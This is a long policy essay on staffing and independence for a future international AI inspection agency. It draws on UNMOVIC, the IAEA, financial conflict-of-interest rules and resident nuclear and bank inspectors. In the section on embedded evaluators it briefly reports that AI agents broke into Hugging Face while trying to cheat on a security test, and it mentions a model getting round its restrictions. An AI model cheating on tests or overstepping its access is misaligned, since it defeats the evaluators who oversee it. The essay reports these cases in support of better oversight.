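UNMOVIC's executive chairman was Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997. His organisational plan, published in April 2000 (United Nations, 2000), followed the Security Council's demand that staff be international civil servants bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. The UN, rather than governments, would pay most of the staff. Outside specialists had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining a roster, and they received UN contracts whenever they were called up. Cost-free experts needed Blix's express approval. The budget came from a share of Iraq's oil sales under a UN programme, so no government could threaten to stop funding a particular post.

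About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. Those still on government contracts could apply for the new jobs in open competition. Blix thought he would probably hire some of them for their knowledge of earlier inspections, but he required complete allegiance to the UN, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*.

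The plan also gave UNMOVIC several decisions that UNSCOM had left to governments. UNMOVIC's planning division chose the members of each team and proposed a chief inspector to Blix. The technical division installed and maintained all equipment, including the communications system. This only partly fixed the weakness of UNSCOM's camera network, because the division could still obtain equipment from governments, and a technician can install a device correctly without knowing everything inside it.

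UNMOVIC trained its inspectors in weapons technology, monitoring, national sensitivities and how to handle hostile situations. Taking the course together gave them some loyalty to one another and let the organisation observe them before they saw anything secret.

A UN contract establishes who currently pays an inspector, but not where she recently worked or whether her former intelligence service has promised to take her back. These terms did not prevent an intelligence officer from resigning and joining UNMOVIC within days.

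### One tip, from arrival to report

A government with intelligence on Iraq's weapons, such as the location of hidden missile engines, could pass it to only two places in UNMOVIC, Blix himself or a small Office for Outside Information. The official in charge of that office had to analyse the intelligence critically and judge whether it would help an inspection. He answered to the head of the information division for administrative matters, but he could share sensitive material only with Blix and people Blix named, so his own superior might never see it.

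Blix wanted tips to be corroborated. The US government's International Information Programs quoted him as saying he had learned at the IAEA that there was "a lot of disinformation" and that an inspectorate needed several sources. UNMOVIC could compare a tip with satellite photographs, trade records and the files of earlier inspections. If the tip still looked plausible, the planning division would propose a date and a team, and would tell only those who needed to know.

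A government that sent UNMOVIC a tip would get no private account of what the inspectors found. UNMOVIC reported to the whole Security Council every three months, and in his notes for a Council meeting in October 2002, Blix (2002) expected to report only significant results. If the tip led to an empty warehouse, the government might never hear about it from UNMOVIC. The government's own satellites could show the inspectors' cars arriving, but not what was inside the warehouse.

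The plan required that the flow of intelligence "must be one-way only" and limited what UNMOVIC could accept to matters relevant to its mandate. UNMOVIC could still ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what kinds of information would help, but such questions inevitably reveal something. If inspectors ask twice about one warehouse and never about another, the government learns which of its tips they take seriously. Blix conceded that anything beyond this dialogue was hard to define and that he would have to use his judgement.

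He defended the rule by appealing to the informants' own interests. He told the Council that they could fairly insist that UNMOVIC protect their sources, but could not expect a trade, because "we are not engaged in some quid pro quo activities". They would benefit because inspectors would go to the right places.

### The proposals of autumn 2002

The United States and Britain challenged that bargain in September 2002, while drafting a resolution that would threaten Iraq with force. CASI, a Cambridge group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, published the first draft, which let any of the Council's five permanent members ask for a place on any inspection team, with the same rights as the team's other members. The five could also recommend sites to inspect, people to interview and data to collect, and "receive a report on the results".

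American and British ministers and officials had agreed on the text in a conference call on 25 September. Iraq feared that places on the teams would help the two countries collect intelligence for military strikes. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, saw "no need to be sympathetic to Iraqi concerns", the Iraq Inquiry found. In the same call she said it was important to include things they could discard later. She may have meant the places on the teams, but the record of the call does not make this clear.

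Two outside analysts made the best argument for closer ties to governments, although they disliked this version of them. In *Understanding the Recent Draft US/British Security Council Resolution on Iraq*, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) recalled that in the 1990s the IAEA's team in Iraq sent Iraq's long technical declarations to key governments, whose specialists commented on them and suggested what to check next. Albright and Hinderstein thought that UNMOVIC's refusal to share would weaken inspections and make governments less willing to hand over valuable intelligence. They also considered it a mistake to require inspectors to be international civil servants instead of letting them remain employees of their home institutions.

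Yet they opposed giving governments places on the teams, because a government's representative might have a different agenda from the inspectors. They preferred to share documents and findings confidentially with key states. That would keep spies off the teams, but it would still give those governments much of what a spy could have told them. Such sharing is more appropriate with a laboratory that helps to interpret a chemical sample than with a ministry that is choosing bombing targets, and an inspectorate may not know which of the two will read its files.

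Blix objected more mildly, saying he took the draft's clause on teams to mean no departure from resolution 1284, which required professional competence and wide geographical recruitment. If so, the clause was perhaps redundant. He welcomed suggestions about sites, but thought inspectors could decide how to run interviews and which data to collect. By then the United States had dropped the places for permanent members from its draft, which CBS News' *Text of Proposed U.S. Resolution on Iraq* printed in October. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) reproduces the final version, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November.

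| | First draft, September | American draft, October | Resolution 1441, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the teams | UNMOVIC and the IAEA, but a permanent member could ask for a place | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | UNMOVIC and the IAEA |
| Who could recommend sites and interviews | Permanent members | All member states | All member states |
| Who received the results | Permanent members | The Security Council | The Security Council |

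The one-way rule survived, although the Council argued mainly about other issues. Kerr (2002), in *U.S., Security Council Debate*, reported that France and Russia were most worried that the resolution would authorise war automatically. The adopted text also required the teams to consist of the "most qualified and experienced experts available". A government with a large weapons programme could cite those words to argue for appointing its own nationals, and the United States and China could do the same if an AI treaty copied them.

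### What independence cost

UNMOVIC had more than two years to train people between the Council's approval of its plan and the return of inspectors to Iraq in November 2002, and the chemistry of nerve agents changed little in that time. An AI agency would have to train its inspectors while companies were replacing the methods the inspectors were learning about. UNMOVIC's roster is the part of its design that suits AI best, because an agency could call up specialists for a month and repeat their training every year. Between missions, though, the specialists would return to their ordinary jobs, many of them at AI companies.

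It is harder to tell how much intelligence UNMOVIC lost because of the one-way rule. In mid-2000 Blix said he had talked to national agencies but had received "nothing significant", according to Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections*. UNMOVIC was not yet in Iraq, so governments had little reason to give it anything. A few weeks after inspections resumed, American officials promised more detailed reports as the number of inspectors grew. There were 113 at the time, and Rice wanted 250 to 300, according to Fox News' *U.S. to Give U.N. Inspectors Better Iraqi Site Intelligence*. The officials said a larger team could act on a tip faster. They did not mention the one-way rule, but it may still have mattered to them.

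Blix said after the war that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had recommended, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. American-led investigators then searched Iraq during the occupation and found no stockpiles either. Freer sharing would not have led UNMOVIC to hidden weapons, because there were none. The Iraqi case does not show whether a government that knew of a real hidden site would have withheld its location from an inspectorate that gave nothing in return.

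### How the IAEA tests what states tell it

The IAEA faces the same problem permanently, and in many countries at once. Since the 1990s it has looked for undeclared nuclear activity as well as checking declared plants, so it uses satellite images, trade data and information from its member states. Tariq Rauf, who once headed the department that coordinated its verification policy, told Gevorgyan (2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*) that a state may report that another is buying nuclear equipment on the black market and ask the IAEA to investigate, but forbid it to show the information to the accused state. The reporting state often insists on remaining anonymous too. Rauf said the IAEA cannot independently verify such information. After careful scrutiny, it may use the information as a reason to ask questions, but it needs more evidence before doing anything else.

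The test has worked well where the IAEA could examine documents and say what was wrong with them. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left that office more than a decade earlier. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

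The papers on Iran's alleged weapons research were harder to assess. The United States gave the IAEA a large set in 2005, and other states added to it. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. In 2011 the IAEA judged the information credible overall, because material from more than ten states agreed on technical details, people and dates. Such agreement is evidence if the sources are independent. But several allied services may be repeating one agent's claims, and the IAEA can find this out only if they tell it where their information comes from.

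The same uncertainty would be a bigger problem for an AI agency, because software leaves less to inspect. Uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can detect years later in a swab from a wall. But inspectors who follow up a tip that a company used a banned training method last spring may find only empty servers.

### The right to refuse an inspector

IAEA inspectors need the consent of the country they are to visit. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states, the agency proposes a named inspector, and the state may object then or at any later time without having to prove anything against that person. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

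A state's right to reject individual inspectors gives it some protection against spies, which is partly why states that distrust one another have accepted inspections at all. It also lets a state remove inspectors because they are effective. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they made up about a third of the core group working there and called the decision disproportionate. Iran had the right to do this, and said it was responding to political pressure from Western governments.

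Iraq had no right to reject inspectors. When it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, the UN Security Council demanded their return, and Iraq let them back in within days. The Council could impose these terms on a defeated state, but the United States and China are very unlikely to accept them from an AI agency.

A workable treaty might let each state reject a fixed share of the listed inspectors, say one in ten each year, and require written reasons for any further refusals. The agency would then have to employ enough inspectors to replace those rejected. If 40 inspectors could read training code expertly and 16 were American, a Chinese ban on Americans would leave 24 to cover all of China. A ban on anyone with an American security clearance might exclude several more. The cap should therefore apply to total refusals, whatever the reasons.

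### The disputes over Iran

The argument about the IAEA's impartiality became much sharper in June 2025. On 31 May the agency had sent its members a critical report on Iran's cooperation. On 12 June its Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites.

Esmail Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western governments used to obtain the resolution and Israel used as a pretext for war. Iranian officials also accused the agency of leaking secrets about the country's nuclear programme. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and inspectors left the country. Grossi defended the agency, saying it had reported what it knew. During the fighting he said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian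 effort to build a nuclear weapon. Baghaei replied that this statement had come too late.

The two sides were arguing about different things. Grossi's statement was consistent with the report, which dealt with undeclared material, missing explanations and a growing stock of highly enriched uranium. A state can break its inspection agreement without building a bomb. But hurried readers could easily mistake a breach for bomb-building, and Iran had some reason to complain that the distinction received attention only after the bombing started.

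Rauf spoke after a 2026 attack on Iran that, like an earlier one, came within days of an IAEA report. He said it was inaccurate to conclude from this timing that the reports had caused the attacks. He blamed member states for much of the politics, saying that Western governments dwelt on Iran's failures at Board meetings while Russia and China stressed its cooperation. He also said that the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget and gives large additional sums, and that many states had seen an earlier Director General as close to Washington. He thought Grossi had considerably improved the agency's standing, but that it remained caught between the two camps. Rauf is a former insider who sits on the advisory board of the Russian institute that published the interview, so he has ties to both sides of the dispute.

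None of these critics has shown that an inspector took instructions, which is all that the oath forbids. Their complaints concern what a report emphasises, when it appears and what others do with it. In October 2002 Blix rejected the idea that inspectors held peace and war in their hands, saying that they reported and the Council decided. When ElBaradei called the inspectors the Council's partners, Blix preferred "servants", according to Global Policy Forum's *Remarks by Dr. Hans Blix & Dr. Mohamed El Baradei* (2002). This division of labour assumes that governments wait for the Council, but the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 without its approval.

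An AI agency's finding about a data centre could set off a similar sequence. The agency could at least publish routine reports on dates fixed a year ahead, which would make it harder to claim that it had timed one to suit an attacker. It could also require staff to state, in the first lines of each report, what the evidence does not establish.

### Whom an AI agency could hire, and who would clear them

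An AI agency should not employ serving intelligence officers, whether on loan or on leave. Such officers have a duty to report to their service, which conflicts with the one-way rule, and one exposed case would discredit every colleague's findings. The agency would still need people who know how services deceive, so it should be able to hire former officers. They should have resigned with no right to return, waited a fixed period, and told the Director General in writing whom they worked for. If a national law forbids a candidate to name her old employer, the agency should turn her down.

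Many services bind their staff to secrecy for life, so even an honest former intelligence officer might recognise a photograph as a known forgery and be unable to explain how she knew. The agency should therefore put her in the office that receives tips, alongside analysts from other countries who can reach their own view, and keep her off inspections of any site her former service would like to see.

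Security clearances raise a separate problem, because governments grant them. When an official in a European Union institution needs to see papers classified at the higher levels, his own country's authorities investigate him, and the institution then authorises him based on their findings. NATO relies on its members in much the same way. This works tolerably among allies. In an AI agency with American and Chinese staff, the same system would let each government decide which of its nationals could do sensitive work, as American loyalty checks once threatened to do at the UN.

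The remedy is to keep the agency's secrets separate from those of governments. The agency would vet all its staff for access to its own material, such as inspection plans, copies of models and companies' training methods. A national clearance would apply only to secrets a government chose to share and to entry to its military sites. If a government withdrew a clearance, the official would lose that access but keep the job and access to all other files. The agency would have to rely partly on national police and employment records when vetting candidates. A hostile government could falsify these, so the agency should also check each candidate's history through former colleagues and published work.

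Suppose the United States tells the agency about a hidden data centre in China, but will show the evidence only to people with an American clearance. Four of the agency's 30 analysts, three Americans and a Briton, have one, and they find the evidence convincing. The other 26 must take their word for it, and the Director General may have to as well. China will say that Americans have convicted it on American evidence. UNSCOM got into this position when Washington decided who could see the results of UNSCOM's own interception.

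Rauf's account of the IAEA's practice suggests a rule under which evidence that only one state's nationals may see could justify a question or an inspection, but not a finding of breach. For that, the agency would need evidence that analysts of several nationalities had examined and that the accused state could answer. Some draft AI treaties would send inspection data to national services, which would abolish the one-way rule.

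The rule would cause little difficulty when a tip points to a building. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that commercial satellites can photograph, so the agency could confirm that it exists without the secret evidence. But if the tip is an intercepted conversation about a forbidden training method, there may be no other evidence. The agency would then have to leave a true accusation unproven, and the government that made it would be tempted to act on its own.

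## Shares, pay and grants from AI companies: disclosure, divestment and recusal

A reviewer who has left an AI lab for good may still own shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts in frontier AI own such shares. It warns that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. An AI agency would recruit from the same group, so it would need rules for staff whose savings still depend on a lab's success.

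### What a former lab employee may still hold

Labs pay many of their engineers partly in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's own, over about four years. Someone who leaves after three years keeps the vested shares and normally loses the rest. If the lab lets the rest vest while she works for the agency, it is in effect paying her a second salary, and the agency should treat the shares that way.

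Some private companies grant units that turn into shares only when the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. A former employee can hold such units for years. She has an interest in the listing going ahead, which a bad inspection report could delay.

An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its value changes by a larger percentage than the share's. If the fixed price is $80 and the share is worth $100, using the option would bring a gain of $20. If the share rises 5 per cent to $105, the gain rises 25 per cent to $25. An official who declared only the present value of her options would therefore understate how much she could gain or lose from a ruling.

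Deferred pay, such as a bonus that the lab owes in instalments, need not depend on the share price, but the lab may be able to withhold it. Vested shares can carry a similar risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested equity of leavers who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms. An inspector covered by such an agreement would have had reason to fear losing the shares as well as a fall in their price.

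Staff may have interests in AI companies other than their own shares. An academic on leave at the agency may run a university group that a lab funds. The lab may also give the group computing credits for its models or machines, which she may not think of as income. Her husband may work for a lab and own shares. American conflict-of-interest law counts a spouse's shares as the official's, but usually treats the spouse's job as a question of impartiality, unless an official decision would affect the spouse's pay or position.

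### Why private shares are hard to sell

Someone who owns shares in Meta or in Alphabet, Google's parent company, can sell them in minutes. Shares in an unlisted lab have no public market, and the company's rules often let it block a sale or buy the shares first. Employees mostly sell through tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy at a set price. The company chooses the date and who may take part.

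A new agency official who wanted to sell her shares would therefore have to ask a favour of the lab she was about to inspect. The lab could help her, or make her wait two years for the next tender offer. Brundage and colleagues list this difficulty among the cases for which auditors still need detailed standards. A stock exchange listing would largely solve the problem, though insiders typically have to wait about six months afterwards before they can sell.

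### How much one ruling could be worth

A hypothetical official holds $2 million in one lab's shares and earns $150,000 a year at the agency. A ruling that moved the share price by 5 per cent would change her wealth by $100,000, or eight months' salary. If one possible ruling would raise the price by 5 per cent and the other would lower it by the same amount, the choice between them would be worth $200,000 to her. If the agency banned a method the lab's products depended on, the price might fall by 30 per cent, costing her $600,000, or four years' salary.

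She would rarely decide alone, which weakens the incentive. If her advice had a one-in-four chance of settling the matter, the $200,000 choice would be worth $50,000 to her on average, which is still a third of a year's salary. She may ignore the incentive completely, as many honest officials would, but neither competing labs nor the government of a rival state could verify that.

The same arithmetic can set a ceiling on holdings. To keep the effect of a 5 per cent move to at most 1 per cent of her salary, or $1,500, the agency would have to limit her holding to $30,000. American rules are somewhat stricter. A federal official may generally work on a case involving a listed company if she and her immediate family own no more than $15,000 of its shares, so a 5 per cent move would be worth at most $750. That exemption does not cover shares in private companies.

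### Disclosure

The mildest remedy is to make officials declare what they own. *Financial Disclosure*, a page of the United Nations staff manual, describes a programme that the UN Ethics Office runs under a 2006 bulletin from the Secretary-General. Every March, certain staff submit a confidential statement covering the previous calendar year. The office uses these statements to identify possible conflicts of interest from investments, private affiliations or outside activities, and advises staff on how to manage them.

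An AI agency could not simply copy this programme. The bulletin applies mainly to officials of director rank and above and to staff who handle purchasing or investments. A mid-ranking inspector would not normally have to file, although her findings could move a company's value by more than any UN purchasing decision. The yearly cycle is also too slow. Shares she acquired in January 2027 would first appear in her March 2028 statement, about 14 months later. Senior American officials must report share trades within 45 days. An AI agency should require a statement before appointing anyone and a report within days of any change.

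Confidentiality makes people more willing to answer fully, but it leaves outsiders to guess, as WHO found over pandemic flu. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped to write WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from companies that made them. WHO had not published those ties. It had also kept secret the names of its advisory committee on the 2009 pandemic, to shield the members from pressure. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. Publishing the information earlier would have done WHO little harm, and the suspicion lasted about a year before the review reported.

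Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. An AI agency's register could cover everyone who signs a finding, naming the companies and giving the value of each holding within a broad range. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose conflicts of interest.

Declaring an interest does not make an official less biased, and may make the official more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high gave inflated advice. They inflated it further when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Estimating coins is very different from assessing a training run, and the estimators had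 nobody else to consult, whereas an agency could reassign the adviser. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

### Recusal

Recusal is the usual next step. In the United States, it is a crime for a federal official to take a substantial part in a matter that would affect her finances or those of her spouse or minor child, unless an exemption or waiver applies. European Union officials may not deal with matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them.

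Recusal works badly for people who run organisations. Brenda Fitzgerald became head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, in July 2017. She held private investments that she could not sell quickly, some of them connected with cancer detection and health records, so she stayed out of matters that affected them. She resigned in January 2018, a day after Politico reported that she had bought tobacco shares while in the job. Her department attributed the resignation to the investments she could not sell, which it said required a broad recusal that limited her ability to do all her duties. A Director General with shares in one large AI lab would face the same limits from the first day.

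Proposed rules for AI auditors differ on who should be recused. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 recuses anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company, but that others on the team could keep theirs if they disclosed it. They would also let recent lab employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task where a long wait after leaving a lab would exclude too many people.

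A lead auditor who owns no shares in AI companies could become a front for a subcontractor who owns many. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing makes the lead auditor answerable for the report, but if she cannot follow the subcontractor's analysis, she has to take it on trust. An inspector relying on an expert on loan would have the same problem.

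The choice of rule has a large effect on staffing. For example, an agency with 100 reviewers might be about to review one of five AI labs. A different 12 reviewers hold shares in each lab, so 60 hold shares in total.

| Rule | Reviewers who may work on the case | Reviewers who may lead it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 100 | 100 |
| Brundage and colleagues: no direct equity in the audited lab for the lead, disclosure for others | 100 | 88 |
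| AEF-1: recusal for direct equity in the audited lab | 88 | 88 |
| Recusal for shares in any of the five labs | 40 | 40 |

AEF-1 also counts family holdings, which would remove a few more reviewers, since some of the 40 without shares would be married to shareholders.

If each review needed eight people and the agency reviewed all five labs at once, it would need 40 reviewers. It could easily find them under AEF-1, but the broadest rule would leave it exactly 40, with nobody to cover for illness or hear an appeal. The agency would also pay the other 60 reviewers a total of $9 million a year, at the salary assumed above, without being able to assign them to any lab. Those 60 would probably include most of the reviewers who had recently worked at one.

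The argument for the broader rule, which also covers shares in rival labs, is that labs compete. A ruling that delayed one lab's model could send customers to the other four. If the audited lab lost 5 per cent of its value and each rival gained 1 per cent, a reviewer with $2 million in a rival would gain $20,000, which gives her a reason to be harsh. A reviewer with the same holding in the audited lab would lose $100,000, a reason to be lenient that is five times as large. American law takes a rival's shares into account when the effect on the rival would be direct and predictable, so whether they count depends on the case.

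Different rules for different kinds of decision make more sense. Whether a lab exceeded a computing limit is a factual question about one company, and the 88 could answer it. A ban on a training method that all five labs use would affect every shareholder, so even AEF-1's rule would disqualify all 60 if the agency applied it to general decisions. The 40 should make that decision, and the 60 could submit written advice that declares their holdings on the first page.

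Research on American drug regulation suggests that shareholders matter less in a large group than critics fear. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At least one adviser or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of them, and only 1 per cent of advisers withdrew. Excluding the voters with conflicts would have made most of the votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority. One biased person has much more weight in an AI review by eight people, or in a finding by two inspectors at a data centre.

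### Blind trusts and compulsory sale

In a blind trust, an owner hands her assets to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling her. The trust removes the conflict only once the trustee has sold the assets she put in, because until then she knows what she owns. American rules therefore treat those assets as hers until the trustee reports that they are gone or nearly worthless.

A blind trust suits a rich official with hundreds of holdings better than an engineer whose only holding is shares in an unlisted lab. The trustee can deal with the lab for her, so she never has to ask it for anything, but he faces the same transfer restrictions and the same wait for a tender offer as she would. She can also estimate the trust's value from news reports of the next funding round. If the shares were listed, the agency could tell her to sell them.

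Divestment, or selling the shares, ends the interest altogether, and some national regulators require it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies whose securities many of its staff may not own. The FDA has a similar ban for many of its staff. EU officials may not keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the interest is large enough to impair their independence.

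A ban on owning shares in AI companies needs an exception for indirect holdings. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI companies are in publicly traded stock indices, so an auditor may own a small part of them through a fund without choosing to. Without an exception, staff would have to give up ordinary savings plans. But the exception should not cover a fund that invests mainly in AI companies, or a large stake in a listed company that owns much of a lab.

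Tax can make a compulsory sale expensive. If an official's shares cost her almost nothing and her country taxes gains at 30 per cent, she would owe about $600,000 on a $2 million sale, in the same year she takes a pay cut. The United States lets officials who must sell postpone the tax if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. An international agency cannot grant tax relief, but its treaty could oblige member states to do so.

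Because labs control sales of their shares, the treaty could also have each member state require labs under its jurisdiction to buy back the shares of any former employee who joins the agency. The lab would have to buy them within 90 days, at the price outside investors last paid. Buying out sixty reviewers with $2 million of shares each would cost the labs $120 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the $6.6 billion of shares that current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold in a single arranged sale in October 2025. Fixing the price in this way would prevent a lab from overpaying as a parting gift.

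An engineer who expects her shares to triple would give up $4 million in expected gains by selling them to join the agency, and no tax rule would compensate her. The engineers most willing to sell would be those who thought their lab overvalued or dangerous. The agency might welcome them, but the labs would have some grounds for saying that its rules selected for critics.

### Refusing to hire shareholders

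An agency could avoid all this by refusing to hire anyone with a financial tie to a lab, which in the example would mean never employing the 60. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a complete ban because they fear it would leave too few qualified auditors.

The paper's authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for the labs and would find it harder to recruit under a strict rule. That interest is a reason to ask which posts need a former lab employee, even if the shortage is real. A Director General or a member of an appeals panel does not have to read training code. The agency could require people in such posts to hold no shares in any lab on the day they start, and give technical reviewers two years to sell.

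If 40 of the 60 shareholders sold in that time, 20 would remain, four with shares in each lab. Recusal for shares in the lab under review would then remove four reviewers instead of 12, and extending recusal to rivals' shares would remove 20 instead of 60. This broader rule is unworkable when the agency opens but might become workable in its third year.

### When the money goes to the organisation

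Recusal and divestment deal with one person's interests, but not with money that the whole organisation depends on. Sukayri (2017), in *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest*, examined whether organisations across the UN system had adequate rules and practices for conflicts of interest. The UN Joint Inspection Unit, the system's inspectorate, published attachments with his review that treat personal and organisational conflicts separately. A reviewer can stand aside if a lab gives computing credits to her university group, but if the lab gives the credits to the agency and all 100 reviewers use them to run their tests, no reviewer is left to take over.

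Auditors measure this kind of dependence by the share of an audit firm's annual fees that comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that the benchmark in other fields is typically 10 or 15 per cent. It does not cover how much of a company an auditor may own, or how much of her savings the shares make up.

Frontier AI has too few companies for these thresholds to work easily. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least ten of them to stay within 10 per cent and seven to stay within 15 per cent. With only five, it would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could also serve other AI companies or do work other than auditing. That other work would carry its own risk if it involved consulting for the same labs. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verifiers to sell advice or repairs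 to the companies they evaluate, a rule modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that restricted accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

A threshold also leaves auditors with an incentive to please the client. AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still think that next year's contract depends on it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They want companies to pay into a compulsory pooled fund, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluator and paying it from the fund. A company could object to the choice by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults, since a bounty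 on faults is also a financial interest.

Who runs the fund matters as much as who pays into it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but would have the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, convene its founding members and provide the first money. That fund could start sooner than one that needs a law, but the companies could stop paying after a bad year. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance.

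From 2028, the US state of Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits. Kalkar and colleagues quote the requirement that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent". An auditor could satisfy a narrow reading of "financially independent" by holding no shares in the company she audits, even if her firm earned a fifth of its income from that company.

For an AI agency, compulsory fees from the labs would be safer than gifts, because the treaty would set the amount in advance. The treaty should also set any computing credits in advance. If the agency needs a lab's machines to test that lab's model, it should be entitled to a fixed amount of computing time, and the lab should have no say in whether the agency gets more. The agency should buy the rest of its computing from suppliers it does not inspect, which may be difficult because some of the largest cloud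 companies also build frontier models.

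## Inspectors stationed inside the companies

An inspector who works at a lab long enough can come to judge matters as the lab does, even if she has sold her shares, is paid only by the agency and doesn't want a job at a lab. The lab's engineers tell her what is normal, and she has no other lab to compare it with. She picks up their vocabulary and may start to call a missing record "noise" or say that a model that got round its restrictions was "being creative". She will also need the same engineers' help next week, so she has more reason than a visitor to avoid hard questions. James Kwak (2014), a legal scholar who studied the financial crisis, calls this "cultural capture". He argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, have higher status or know socially.

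The reason to take that risk is that visiting evaluators arrive too late, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. In the past, outside evaluators tested the finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds anyway.

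### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site. They live nearby and can enter almost any part of the plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them a rent-free office and forbid the owner's staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

An inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years. The limit breaks her ties to people there, but it does much less to change her idea of acceptable risk, because she usually moves to another plant in the same industry.

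The best-known failure under this system happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. An NRC task force found that the agency's staff had known about acid deposits and other symptoms without recognising what they meant. Inspectors may have got used to deposits they saw at every shutdown, or they may have lacked the expertise to interpret them, and the evidence fits both explanations.

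NRC staff who did not work at the plant showed clearer signs of deference. In late 2001 they wanted reactors at risk of this kind of damage to shut for inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

### Bank examiners in New York

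The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks, and for years its examiners had desks inside them. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff, one of whom told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up.

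Beim put much of the blame on the New York Fed's own culture. Employees were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus in meetings watered down the examiners' findings. He recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired in the following years. She started in October 2011 on the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to soften that finding, she refused, and they dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014.

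The recordings are more useful than her account of the dismissal because they let outsiders hear the examiners' deference to Goldman. In one, the team's leader describes a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners then meet Goldman's staff and ask about it politely. Afterwards one examiner suggests reassuring Goldman that their questions were not criticism, because the Fed wanted it to keep disclosing such deals. He had been offered nothing and was protecting his source of information.

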